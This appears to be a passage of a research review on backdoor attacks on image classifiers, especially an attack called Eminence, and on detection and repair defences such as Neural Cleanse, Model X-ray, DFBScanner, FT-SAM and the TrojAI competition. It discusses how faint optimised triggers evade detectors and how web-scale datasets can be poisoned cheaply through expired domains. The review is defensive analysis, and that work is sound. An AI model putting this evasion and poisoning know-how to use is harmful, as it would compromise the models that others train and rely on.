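| Airplane | Car | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 95 | 79 | 9 | 102 | 84 | 91 | 76 | 98 | 86 |

The median mask size is 87, and the median distance from it is 8. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives a unit of about 11.9. The cat mask is 78 below the median, or 6.6 units, well past the usual limit of 2. The deer mask, the next furthest from the median, is 1.3 units away. The defender would conclude that the model has a backdoor and that "cat" is the target class.

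### Why a faint pattern over the whole image is harder to find

Eminence blends its trigger into an image with the same formula, except that every mask value equals the blend weight α. Neural Cleanse could therefore represent the trigger exactly, but the mask wouldn't be small. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so a weight of 0.1 gives a mask size of 102, as large as the largest in the example, and a weight of 0.2 gives 205. A weight of 0.05 gives 51, which would count as an outlier in the example, but Eminence works less well at that weight.

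The search could still succeed by finding a smaller pattern that activates the same backdoor. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on 1,200 backdoored models. It detected all 20 handwritten-digit models, which had simple BadNets patches. On three other datasets, which included fainter and more complex triggers, it detected between 53% and 70% of the models. The paper reports an overall detection rate of 45.33%, but its figures for the separate datasets give 58.3%.

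Later methods search in feature space, where a faint trigger may have a large effect. FeatureRE looks for a change that moves images into a separate region of that space. BTI-DBF identifies the features it attributes to a backdoor, then trains a network to generate triggers that strongly alter those features and leave the others mostly unchanged.

This approach might suit Eminence, whose trigger gathers images of every class into a tight cluster. But FeatureRE relies on the triggered images staying apart from genuine images of the target class, and training may merge the two groups. FeatureRE also did no better overall than Neural Cleanse in tests by Yu and colleagues, detecting 43.67% of the backdoored models.

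Xu and Koffas (2025) ran a harder test in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. They trained 60 models with their own attack, Grond, whose trigger is also an optimised pattern. FeatureRE detected none of them, Neural Cleanse detected eight, and BTI-DBF detected 11. Neural Cleanse caught five models out of 20 at a poison rate of 5%, but only one at 0.5%. Because Grond was designed to resist defences, these results may understate how well the detectors would do against Eminence.

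### Patterns that work on clean models

Clean models also have universal adversarial perturbations, so finding a faint pattern that sends most images to one class doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. This is a particular problem with Eminence because the attacker makes the trigger on an unpoisoned surrogate model, so the pattern a defender recovers from the backdoored model could look much like one from a clean model.

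Comparing the classes only partly solves this, because universal patterns tend to favour a few dominant labels. Neural Cleanse could therefore wrongly flag one of these labels as a backdoor target, even in a clean model.

Detection methods sometimes raise false alarms on clean models. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse flagged 29 of the 210 clean models. Xu and Koffas report that Unicorn, another inversion method, tends to name every class as a target, even in models trained only on clean data. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) suggests that some false alarms occur because clean models can contain "natural" backdoors, which arise in training without any poison.

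A better comparison would be with clean models of the same architecture, trained on similar data. Suppose the faintest pattern that sends 80% of images to one class in such models usually changes pixels by 8 to 12 brightness levels. A suspect model that needs a change of only 3 levels would then deserve attention. Nobody has reported whether Eminence's five poisoned images reduce the required change enough to stand out.

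### Alternative triggers

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (March 2026) examined whether patterns other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor. They computed a "backdoor direction" in feature space by averaging the features of triggered images and subtracting the average for the same images without the trigger. They then searched for small changes that produced the target class and moved the features in this direction.

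To check that the direction toward the triggered features was meaningful, the researchers moved the features of 100 clean images along it in a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor. After 60% of the distance, the average probability of the target class had risen from about 7% to about 90%.

Alternative triggers also worked on models that defences had apparently repaired. After two repair methods, the original triggers of four attacks succeeded between 8% and 21% of the time on CIFAR-10, while alternative triggers succeeded between 63% and 87%. Testing only the original trigger can therefore make a repair look more complete than it is. Abad and colleagues also see an advantage for defenders, who can discover a backdoor without recovering the attacker's exact pattern.

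The original triggers had almost no effect on clean models, but the paper doesn't report a search for alternative triggers on those models. The search makes a separate change for each image, and such adversarial examples usually fool ordinary networks too. It also rewards movement along the backdoor direction, so this movement isn't independent evidence that the backdoor caused the wrong answer.

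In the same study, an ordinary adversarial attack aimed at the target class without using the backdoor direction succeeded on at least 97% of images for three of the four CIFAR-10 backdoors. Running both searches on clean models would show how much of this success depends on the backdoor.

This method would be of little use to an Eminence attacker because it needs the finished model's internals as well as the original trigger. Abad and colleagues leave universal alternative triggers, which would work on many images, for future work.

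### Detection from the shape of the decision boundary

*Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines how a model divides up the space around clean images, without trying to reconstruct a trigger. The defender takes three clean pictures, such as a frog, a ship and a dog, and treats each as a point in image space. The three points define a plane, and every other point on it is a mixture of the three pictures, often an unnatural one. The defender then has the model classify a grid of 100 by 100 points on this plane and colours each point by its predicted class.

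In a clean model, the classes of the three pictures usually cover much of the plot. In many backdoored models, their regions shrink and the target class surrounds them, sometimes filling 80% to 90% of the plot. Su and colleagues attribute this to the backdoor's shortcut, which lets a small change to an image switch the model's prediction to the target class.

Model X-ray turns the plot into two measurements. One is the share of the area that belongs to the three original classes. The other is the Rényi entropy, which is low when one class dominates:

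H = (1/(1 − a)) log(Σ pᵢᵃ)

Here pᵢ is class i's share of the plot, and a is usually 10. If four classes each fill a quarter of the plot, H is about 1.39. If one class fills 80%, H is about 0.25. In one test on CIFAR-10, the threshold for calling a model backdoored was 0.873.

The detector averages results over 20 plots, which requires 60 clean images and 200,000 classifications. It needs only the model's predicted labels, not its probabilities or weights, and took about 36 seconds per CIFAR-10 model.

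Su and colleagues tested seven attacks on four combinations of dataset and architecture, with 20 clean and 140 backdoored models for each combination. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The average AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.985 for the two measurements and from 0.768 to 0.890 for Neural Cleanse.

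None of the seven attacks used a boundary-seeking trigger like Eminence's. The usual poison rate was 10%, and detection became less reliable at 1%, partly because some of the attacks worked less well. In a separate test, the entropy measurement failed to detect Blended. Eminence blends in its pattern in the same way, so it may also be hard to detect.

Model X-ray might also work because, according to Feng and colleagues' Proposition 1, the poisoned model should assign nearly every image in the ambiguous band to the target class, with or without the trigger. Some mixtures of a cat picture and a dog picture probably have features in that band. If the proposition held literally, the target class would appear between the clean images on the plots. Normal-looking plots would suggest that the backdoor affects little besides triggered images. Running Model X-ray on an Eminence model would therefore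 test the proposition as well as the detector.

### Detection from queries alone

Zhang and colleagues' detector also works without access to the model's internals, but it uses output scores as well as final answers. It covers triggers that are either single-coloured polygons, such as a sticker on a road sign, or photo filters that change the colours of the whole picture.

To find polygon triggers, the detector pastes coloured squares of several sizes onto clean images and counts how often the model confidently gives a wrong answer. Squares are a good enough substitute for other polygons because the backdoor usually responds to a range of shapes. The exact position also matters little, but size and colour matter a great deal. If this test finds no backdoor, the detector tries five known photo filters.

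The query-only detector had an AUROC of 0.90 on 288 models from TrojAI, a public collection of clean and backdoored models. (The abstract gives 0.93.) ABS, a method that examines the model's internal units, scored 0.91 on the same number of models. The query-only detector did almost as well without access to those units, and it took about 20 minutes per model.

Zhang and colleagues did not test faint optimised patterns, and their search is unlikely to find one. It tries squares in nine sizes and a few random colours, which covers the possible squares reasonably well, but a pattern with a separate value for every pixel has far too many possibilities to guess at random. A defender could instead use queries to estimate which changes move images towards each class. AEVA, another query-only detector, does this and then looks for a few unusually large values in the result. This should work better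 on a small patch than on a faint pattern that spreads its effect over the whole image.

### Reading the final layer

DFBScanner, a detector that Yu and colleagues published in May 2026, reads only the weights and biases in the network's last layer, so it needs no images or queries. It takes about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor.

The last layer has a list of weights, wₜ, for the target class. When training reaches a poisoned image labelled t, it changes these weights in proportion to

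(1 − pₜ) × (features of the poisoned image)

where pₜ is the probability the model currently gives to class t. Early in training pₜ is small, so each poisoned image pulls the target's weights strongly towards the features of triggered images. After thousands of such pulls, the target class may have unusually large weights, an unusually high bias or an oddly shaped distribution of weights.

The trace varies with the attack and architecture, so DFBScanner can use up to 62 measurements of each class. It combines them into a profile of the model and compares that profile with the average for clean models. If the two differ too much, it flags the model and reports the highest-scoring class as the target.

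In the paper's headline result, DFBScanner caught 97.17% of backdoored models and falsely flagged 0.95% of clean ones. Although the abstract mentions more than 5,000 backdoored models, these figures come from a smaller set of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. On the main set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, DFBScanner caught 97.22% of the backdoored models and falsely flagged 4.19% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the two rates were 90.16% and 7.14%. At the 4.19% rate, a website that scanned 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, would get about 420 false alarms.

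DFBScanner also needs preparation. Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the measurements and thresholds for each architecture and dataset. When they used only a random half of the attacks for this, the detection rate fell by about two points on CIFAR-10 and hardly changed elsewhere, so the preparation doesn't have to include every attack.

They also tested the detector without any preparation, by looking for outliers in a group of mostly clean models. It caught 51 of 54 backdoored models, three for each architecture and dataset, and raised no false alarms. This version may be more useful for a site that hosts many similar models.

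The tests didn't include a boundary-seeking trigger, and the standard poison rate was 10%. At that rate, 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images affect the target class's weights, compared with five in Eminence, so Eminence's trace in the last layer could be fainter. But an Eminence model must still give the target class the highest score on triggered images. DFBScanner might detect the backdoor if training achieves this mainly by changing the last layer, but may find little if training changes the earlier layers instead.

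An attacker who controls the training can also evade the detector, but the Eminence attacker doesn't have that control. In one test of such an attack, the detector caught only 2.5% of the backdoored models, although the attack also worked less well.

### Twelve attacks and 17 defences

Many attacks that leave little trace in images or features are still vulnerable to defences that change the model's weights. Xu and Koffas tested 12 attacks and 17 defences, nine of which try to repair the model. They counted an attack as defeated if its success rate fell below 60%. On CIFAR-10, every attack was defeated by at least one repair method.

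Four of the nine methods prune the network by removing or disabling the channels that seem to carry the backdoor. ANP finds these channels by adding harmful noise to the weights and seeing which channels matter most. CLP needs no images, because it uses only the weights to calculate how strongly each channel can amplify its input, then removes the extreme ones. The other five methods fine-tune the model by training it for a short time longer, usually on clean images.

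These are some of the success rates on CIFAR-10 before and after repair:

| Attack | Before repair | ANP | CLP | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 1.1% | 49.0% | 44.0% | 2.8% |
| Blended | 100% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 99.6% | 1.7% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| AdvDoor | 100% | 28.8% | 6.1% | 68.7% | 1.2% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 49.2% | 97.8% | 92.9% | 24.0% |

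FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning, was the most consistent method. Clean accuracy usually fell by only one to three percentage points. WaNet is particularly hard for people to see, yet all nine repair methods reduced its success rate to below 5%.

AdvDoor and Narcissus are the attacks closest to Eminence, because they also optimise their triggers on a surrogate model. They were harder to remove on ImageNet200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes. FT-SAM cut the success rate of BadNets to 2.2% and of Blended to 0.4% there, but AdvDoor still succeeded 98.9% of the time and Narcissus 83.4%. AdvDoor stayed above the 60% limit against all three repair methods tested there. The finding that some weight-based defence stops every attack therefore holds for CIFAR-10 but, among the methods tried, not for ImageNet200. The ImageNet200 test also used a different network, so the larger pictures may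 not be the reason for the difference.

Optimised triggers may resist repair because they rely on features the model also needs for ordinary images. They may also work partly without any backdoor, in which case repair can't fully stop them. Each trigger's success rate on a clean model would help separate these explanations, but the study's main tables don't include it. In a test on one network with a similar optimised trigger and ordinary poisoned training, FT-SAM reduced the success rate from 96.8% to 2.4%. The pattern therefore had almost no effect of its own on the repaired model, which counts against the second explanation, at least for that network.

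Xu and Koffas then built Grond to resist weight-based defences, and it resisted them better than the 12 earlier attacks did. This fits Tajalli and colleagues' finding that, among the attacks they compared, Grond left the smallest traces in the model's weights.

### Eminence after repair

Feng and colleagues tried NAD, FT-SAM and ABL on Eminence, and its success rate stayed above 85% after all three.

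Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes the suspect model to respond most strongly to the same parts of a picture as a second model, called the teacher. If the suspect model responds most strongly to a patch in the corner of a photo of a dog, while the teacher responds most strongly to the dog, training corrects the difference. This may help less against a trigger that covers the whole picture, because such a trigger doesn't draw the suspect model's response to any one place.

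FT-SAM fine-tunes the model on clean images while trying to keep its error low even if the weights change slightly:

minimise over θ: the largest value of L(θ + e) for any small change e

Here θ is the weights and L is the error. Suppose the error is 0.1, but a small change to the weights would raise it to 0.9. Ordinary fine-tuning would have little error left to reduce, while FT-SAM would try to lower the 0.9. This tends to shrink the unusually large weights that many backdoors depend on.

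Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) works during training. It assumes that models learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, so it sets aside the images whose error falls fastest and later trains the model to unlearn them. That assumption is reasonable when thousands of images share a trigger, but doubtful when only five do. If ABL set aside 1% of CIFAR-10, at least 495 of the 500 images would be clean. ABL's failure against Eminence is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to remove.

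FT-SAM's failure against Eminence is more informative, because it is the only repair method that both studies used. It reduced Narcissus's success rate from 99.6% to 24.0% on CIFAR-10, even though Narcissus used far more poisoned images than Eminence's five and so might seem harder to erase. Feng and colleagues argue that Eminence survives because it changes how the model arranges its features instead of adding an artefact that is easy to remove. A related explanation is the sparse gap between classes. If few clean images have features near the triggered ones, fine-tuning on clean images may leave that region mostly unchanged.

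The lack of a clean-model test also makes this result hard to interpret. If the trigger already sent 85% of images to the target class in an unpoisoned model, even a perfect repair would leave a success rate of 85%.

The result also depends on the strength of the repair. Feng and colleagues' summary table lists WaNet and Narcissus as resistant to repair, but Xu and Koffas found that FT-SAM defeated both on CIFAR-10. The two groups may have used different settings or amounts of clean data. Running FT-SAM on BadNets and Eminence with the same settings would show whether the repair was working properly.

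Feng and colleagues tried none of the pruning methods in Xu and Koffas's study. CLP would be simple to add because it needs no images, but its effect is hard to predict from the results for similar attacks. On CIFAR-10, it reduced AdvDoor's success rate to 6.1% but left Narcissus's at 97.8%.

Xu and Koffas describe another defence, PDB, in which the trainer deliberately adds a backdoor during training to override any that the poisoned data introduces. This could suit a case like Eminence, since the trainer wouldn't have to find the five poisoned images and could use many more than five images to establish the added backdoor. But Xu and Koffas didn't include PDB among the 17 defences they tested, and Feng and colleagues didn't try it on Eminence either.

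## Blind competitions and observation of live data collections

Researchers who publish a new attack or detector usually choose the models, settings and competing methods for their own tests, and they know which models contain a backdoor. In a blind competition, the organisers withhold that information from entrants. Datasets and models in real use offer another check, because nobody arranged them to suit an experiment. Neither kind of evidence covers Eminence directly, but together they show how well detectors work on unfamiliar models and whether an outsider could get images into real training data.

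### How TrojAI kept its answers hidden

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme to produce software that detects backdoors, which it calls trojans, before anyone deploys a model. The programme began work in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its methods and results. The competing teams wrote some of the report's chapters, but NIST ran the tests.

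TrojAI focused on finished models because organisations often get models from suppliers without seeing the training data. It mostly did not cover searching training sets for poisoned images. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the competition, about half with backdoors. The models' tasks included classifying images and text, playing simple games and recognising malware.

NIST divided the models for most rounds into three sets. It published the training set with the answers so teams could build their detectors, and kept the test and holdout sets secret. In the image round of February 2021, the training set had 1,007 models and the other two had 288 each. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained software package, which NIST ran on its own machines without an internet connection. The teams therefore couldn't examine the hidden models by hand.

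A team could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours and could, in principle, use its scores to learn about the test set. The holdout set was a check on this, because a detector that had adapted to the test set would do worse on the holdout models.

NIST first scored detectors by cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the detector gave to the right answer. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half of that. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a detector that gives the right answer a probability of only 1% scores 4.6. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones. NIST later made AUROC its main measure, which avoids this problem.

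### Results for image classifiers

Three teams' trigger-inversion methods had these AUROCs in the image-classification rounds:

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

The best scores stayed close to 0.9, so the best detectors ranked a backdoored model above a clean one about nine times in ten. The teams may still have made progress, because NIST tried to make each round harder than the last and cut the number of published training models from over 1,000 in the earlier rounds to 288 in September 2022.

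Other detectors did better than SRI's trigger inversion in that last round. NIST analysed 96 submissions from six teams, and their average AUROC was 0.924. One team's 19 submissions averaged 0.959. These averages overstate the field's performance because the analysis included only submissions with an AUROC of at least about 0.85.

NIST ran each detector from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds on the models from all three. Many detectors that did well on their own round did poorly on the others, even though all the models were image classifiers. One team that included Purdue improved in this respect, and by February 2021 some of its detectors also did well on the August 2020 models.

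Detectors also tended to do better on the published models than on the hidden ones. But they did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not learned the answers through repeated submissions. These results are a reason for caution about detectors such as DFBScanner, whose designers trained both the models used to prepare it and the models used to test it.

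### Whether the triggers resembled Eminence's

Reese and colleagues describe two kinds of image trigger: coloured polygons, placed on a traffic sign or in the street scene behind it, and photo filters such as a sepia tone. Zhang and colleagues' query-only detector covers the same two kinds. Neither is a faint pattern optimised on a surrogate model, as Eminence's trigger is, so the TrojAI results don't directly show how well the detectors would find Eminence.

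Some triggers worked only under certain conditions. A polygon might work only on one class of sign, only in one part of the picture, or only if it was red. To teach a model such a condition, NIST also trained it on correctly labeled images that contained the trigger but didn't meet the condition. A model could contain up to four triggers.

The filters were easier to detect than the polygons. In September 2022, detection accuracy was more than 20% lower on backdoored models without a filter trigger. Reese and colleagues suggest that changing the whole image may be a poor way to evade detection.

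I doubt that this applies to Eminence. Filters change an image strongly and only a limited number are common, so a team can prepare for them, but not for every possible faint pattern. Reese and colleagues also point out that trigger inversion, the main method teams used against polygons, assumes a trigger that is consistent and small in feature space. Eminence's trigger is consistent, but its optimisation is meant to move the features of images from many classes a long way.

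The TrojAI results also leave it unclear whether a backdoored model is harder to detect when less of its data is poisoned. An analysis of the February 2021 round found that detection accuracy varied by about 8% with the share of images that carried the trigger. According to the analysis's discussion section, detection became harder as this share rose, but its conclusion lists models with a lower share among the difficult ones. The analysis covered only about 300 models out of roughly 900 million possible combinations of settings, so even a consistent answer would have been tentative.

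NIST designed its triggers to work almost every time and left out models that missed its accuracy requirements. The official scores therefore apply to reliable backdoors. They suit a comparison with Eminence, which is supposedly reliable too, but we can infer little from them about attacks that succeed only occasionally.

### Patches that fool clean models

Eminence's published results don't include a test of the trigger on an unpoisoned model, but one of the TrojAI experiments is relevant to that question. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory took clean and backdoored models from the September 2022 round and optimised a patch for each to make it misread a sign in a consistent way. The most relevant patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign, like the polygons NIST had used as triggers.

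On some backdoored models, these small patches succeeded more than 80% of the time. In 73% of the cases where NIST had planted a trigger for the same class of sign, the search in effect rediscovered the backdoor, because the patch produced the same wrong answer as NIST's trigger and often looked similar too.

Patches that shared neither a source nor a target class with a planted trigger worked about as well on clean models as on backdoored ones. The planted triggers differed mainly in reliability, since they worked almost every time and the other patches generally did not.

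NIST had tried to make this distinction easier by training many of the models to resist adversarial examples. An ordinary victim might not do so, and clean and backdoored models could then overlap more. But the training may also have led detectors to flag clean models wrongly, since in some rounds the clean models that most detectors flagged tended to be those trained most strongly this way.

### What TrojAI concluded

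Reese and colleagues conclude that reducing the threat is feasible but not simple. They call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, although it takes a lot of computation. Analysing the weights is faster and works best on small models when the defender has similar models to compare them with. In large models, the traces of a backdoor can be too small to stand out.

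They are less optimistic about repair, and describe the complete removal of a backdoor without harming the model as an unsolved problem. TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of the clean accuracy kept)

If a repair cut the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In the image round of June 2024, a simple pruning method scored 0.52. It reduced the clean models' accuracy to 51%, so a customer who used it as a precaution could badly damage a good model.

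SRI's best method scored 0.94 according to one part of the report and 0.97 according to another. The method compares the network's internal signals for an incoming image with those for 300 reference images, then corrects the signals if necessary. Either score is impressive, but SRI had trained the method on backdoored models from an earlier TrojAI round, and a defender facing a new kind of trigger would have no such examples.

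### Getting images into a live dataset

TrojAI's organisers planted the backdoors themselves, so the competition couldn't show how easily an outsider might plant one. Carlini and colleagues (2023) studied that question in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, using ten large datasets that were in use.

The compilers of many such datasets may publish only a list of web addresses, for reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, and leave each user to download the images. An image can change before a user downloads it. Web domains also expire and change owners, so a stranger may control what an old address delivers.

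Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned web images, for about $60 in 2022. Eminence needs the same share, which would be about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M.

The two figures are strikingly similar, but that doesn't show that Eminence would work on such a collection. Feng and colleagues tested small pictures in at most 200 classes, while models trained on these collections learn from captions. Their datasets are also fixed archives, which don't have this weakness. Nobody has shown the cheap access and the high success rates on the same kind of dataset.

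The study describes a second weakness, in datasets built from periodic copies of websites that the public can edit. Someone could make a harmful edit just before the copy, and it would stay in the dataset even if a moderator soon removed it from the site. The proposed defence is to copy pages in random order, or to wait before including new material so that moderators have time to reverse bad edits.

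The remedy for the lists of addresses is an integrity check. Whoever compiles the list records a digital fingerprint of each image, and the downloading software rejects any file that no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues contributed changes to the most popular downloading program so that it supports these checks.

Fingerprint checks protect against images altered after the list was made, but only for people who use the checks, and only if the compiler recorded the fingerprints. A strict check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as when a website saves its pictures at a smaller size, so users may lose genuine images. If an attacker uploads a few altered photographs and waits for the compiler to collect them, those photographs would pass every later check.

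### Recorded cases

In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". They report that trials of TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. Neither group names a confirmed case of a backdoored image classifier in use.

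The real incidents that Reese and colleagues list are other kinds of attack. People have uploaded model files containing malicious code, which can harm a user's computer without a trigger. Spammers have tried to shift what Gmail's filter counts as spam. An intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that backdoors are rare. A successful attack leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged, so the victim has little reason to investigate. If the attacker uses the trigger only a few times, each wrong answer looks like an ordinary classifier mistake. A company that discovered a backdoor might also prefer not to announce it.

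A scan that finds no backdoors is weak evidence of their absence if the detector often misses them. Suppose a scan of 300 models finds none. If the scanner detects 80% of models with polygon triggers, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.2% of models in the wider population have such triggers. If it detects only 5% of models with faint optimised triggers, the same result is compatible with almost 20% of models having one. The detection rate for Eminence is unknown because no one has published a test of a whole-model detector on it.

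I would guess that backdoored image classifiers are rare in practice, mostly because few people can both influence the training data and show images to the finished model, and because someone who only wants to break into a computer can more simply put malicious code in a model file. The lack of reported cases is weaker evidence.

### Official guidance

The main US government reference is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks. It is meant to give security specialists and machine-learning researchers a common vocabulary, and it covers attacks on both training data and finished models. NIST describes its advice on managing these risks as voluntary.

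Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or a certification body test models before critical use. They also advise combining several safeguards, such as choosing data sources carefully, recording where a model came from, filtering inputs and monitoring for odd behaviour.

Checks on data sources may matter most against an attack like Eminence. Tests of a finished model can miss an unfamiliar kind of trigger, as the results across TrojAI's rounds suggest. A record of who supplied each image would let a trainer remove everything from a contributor who later proved dishonest, whatever the trigger.
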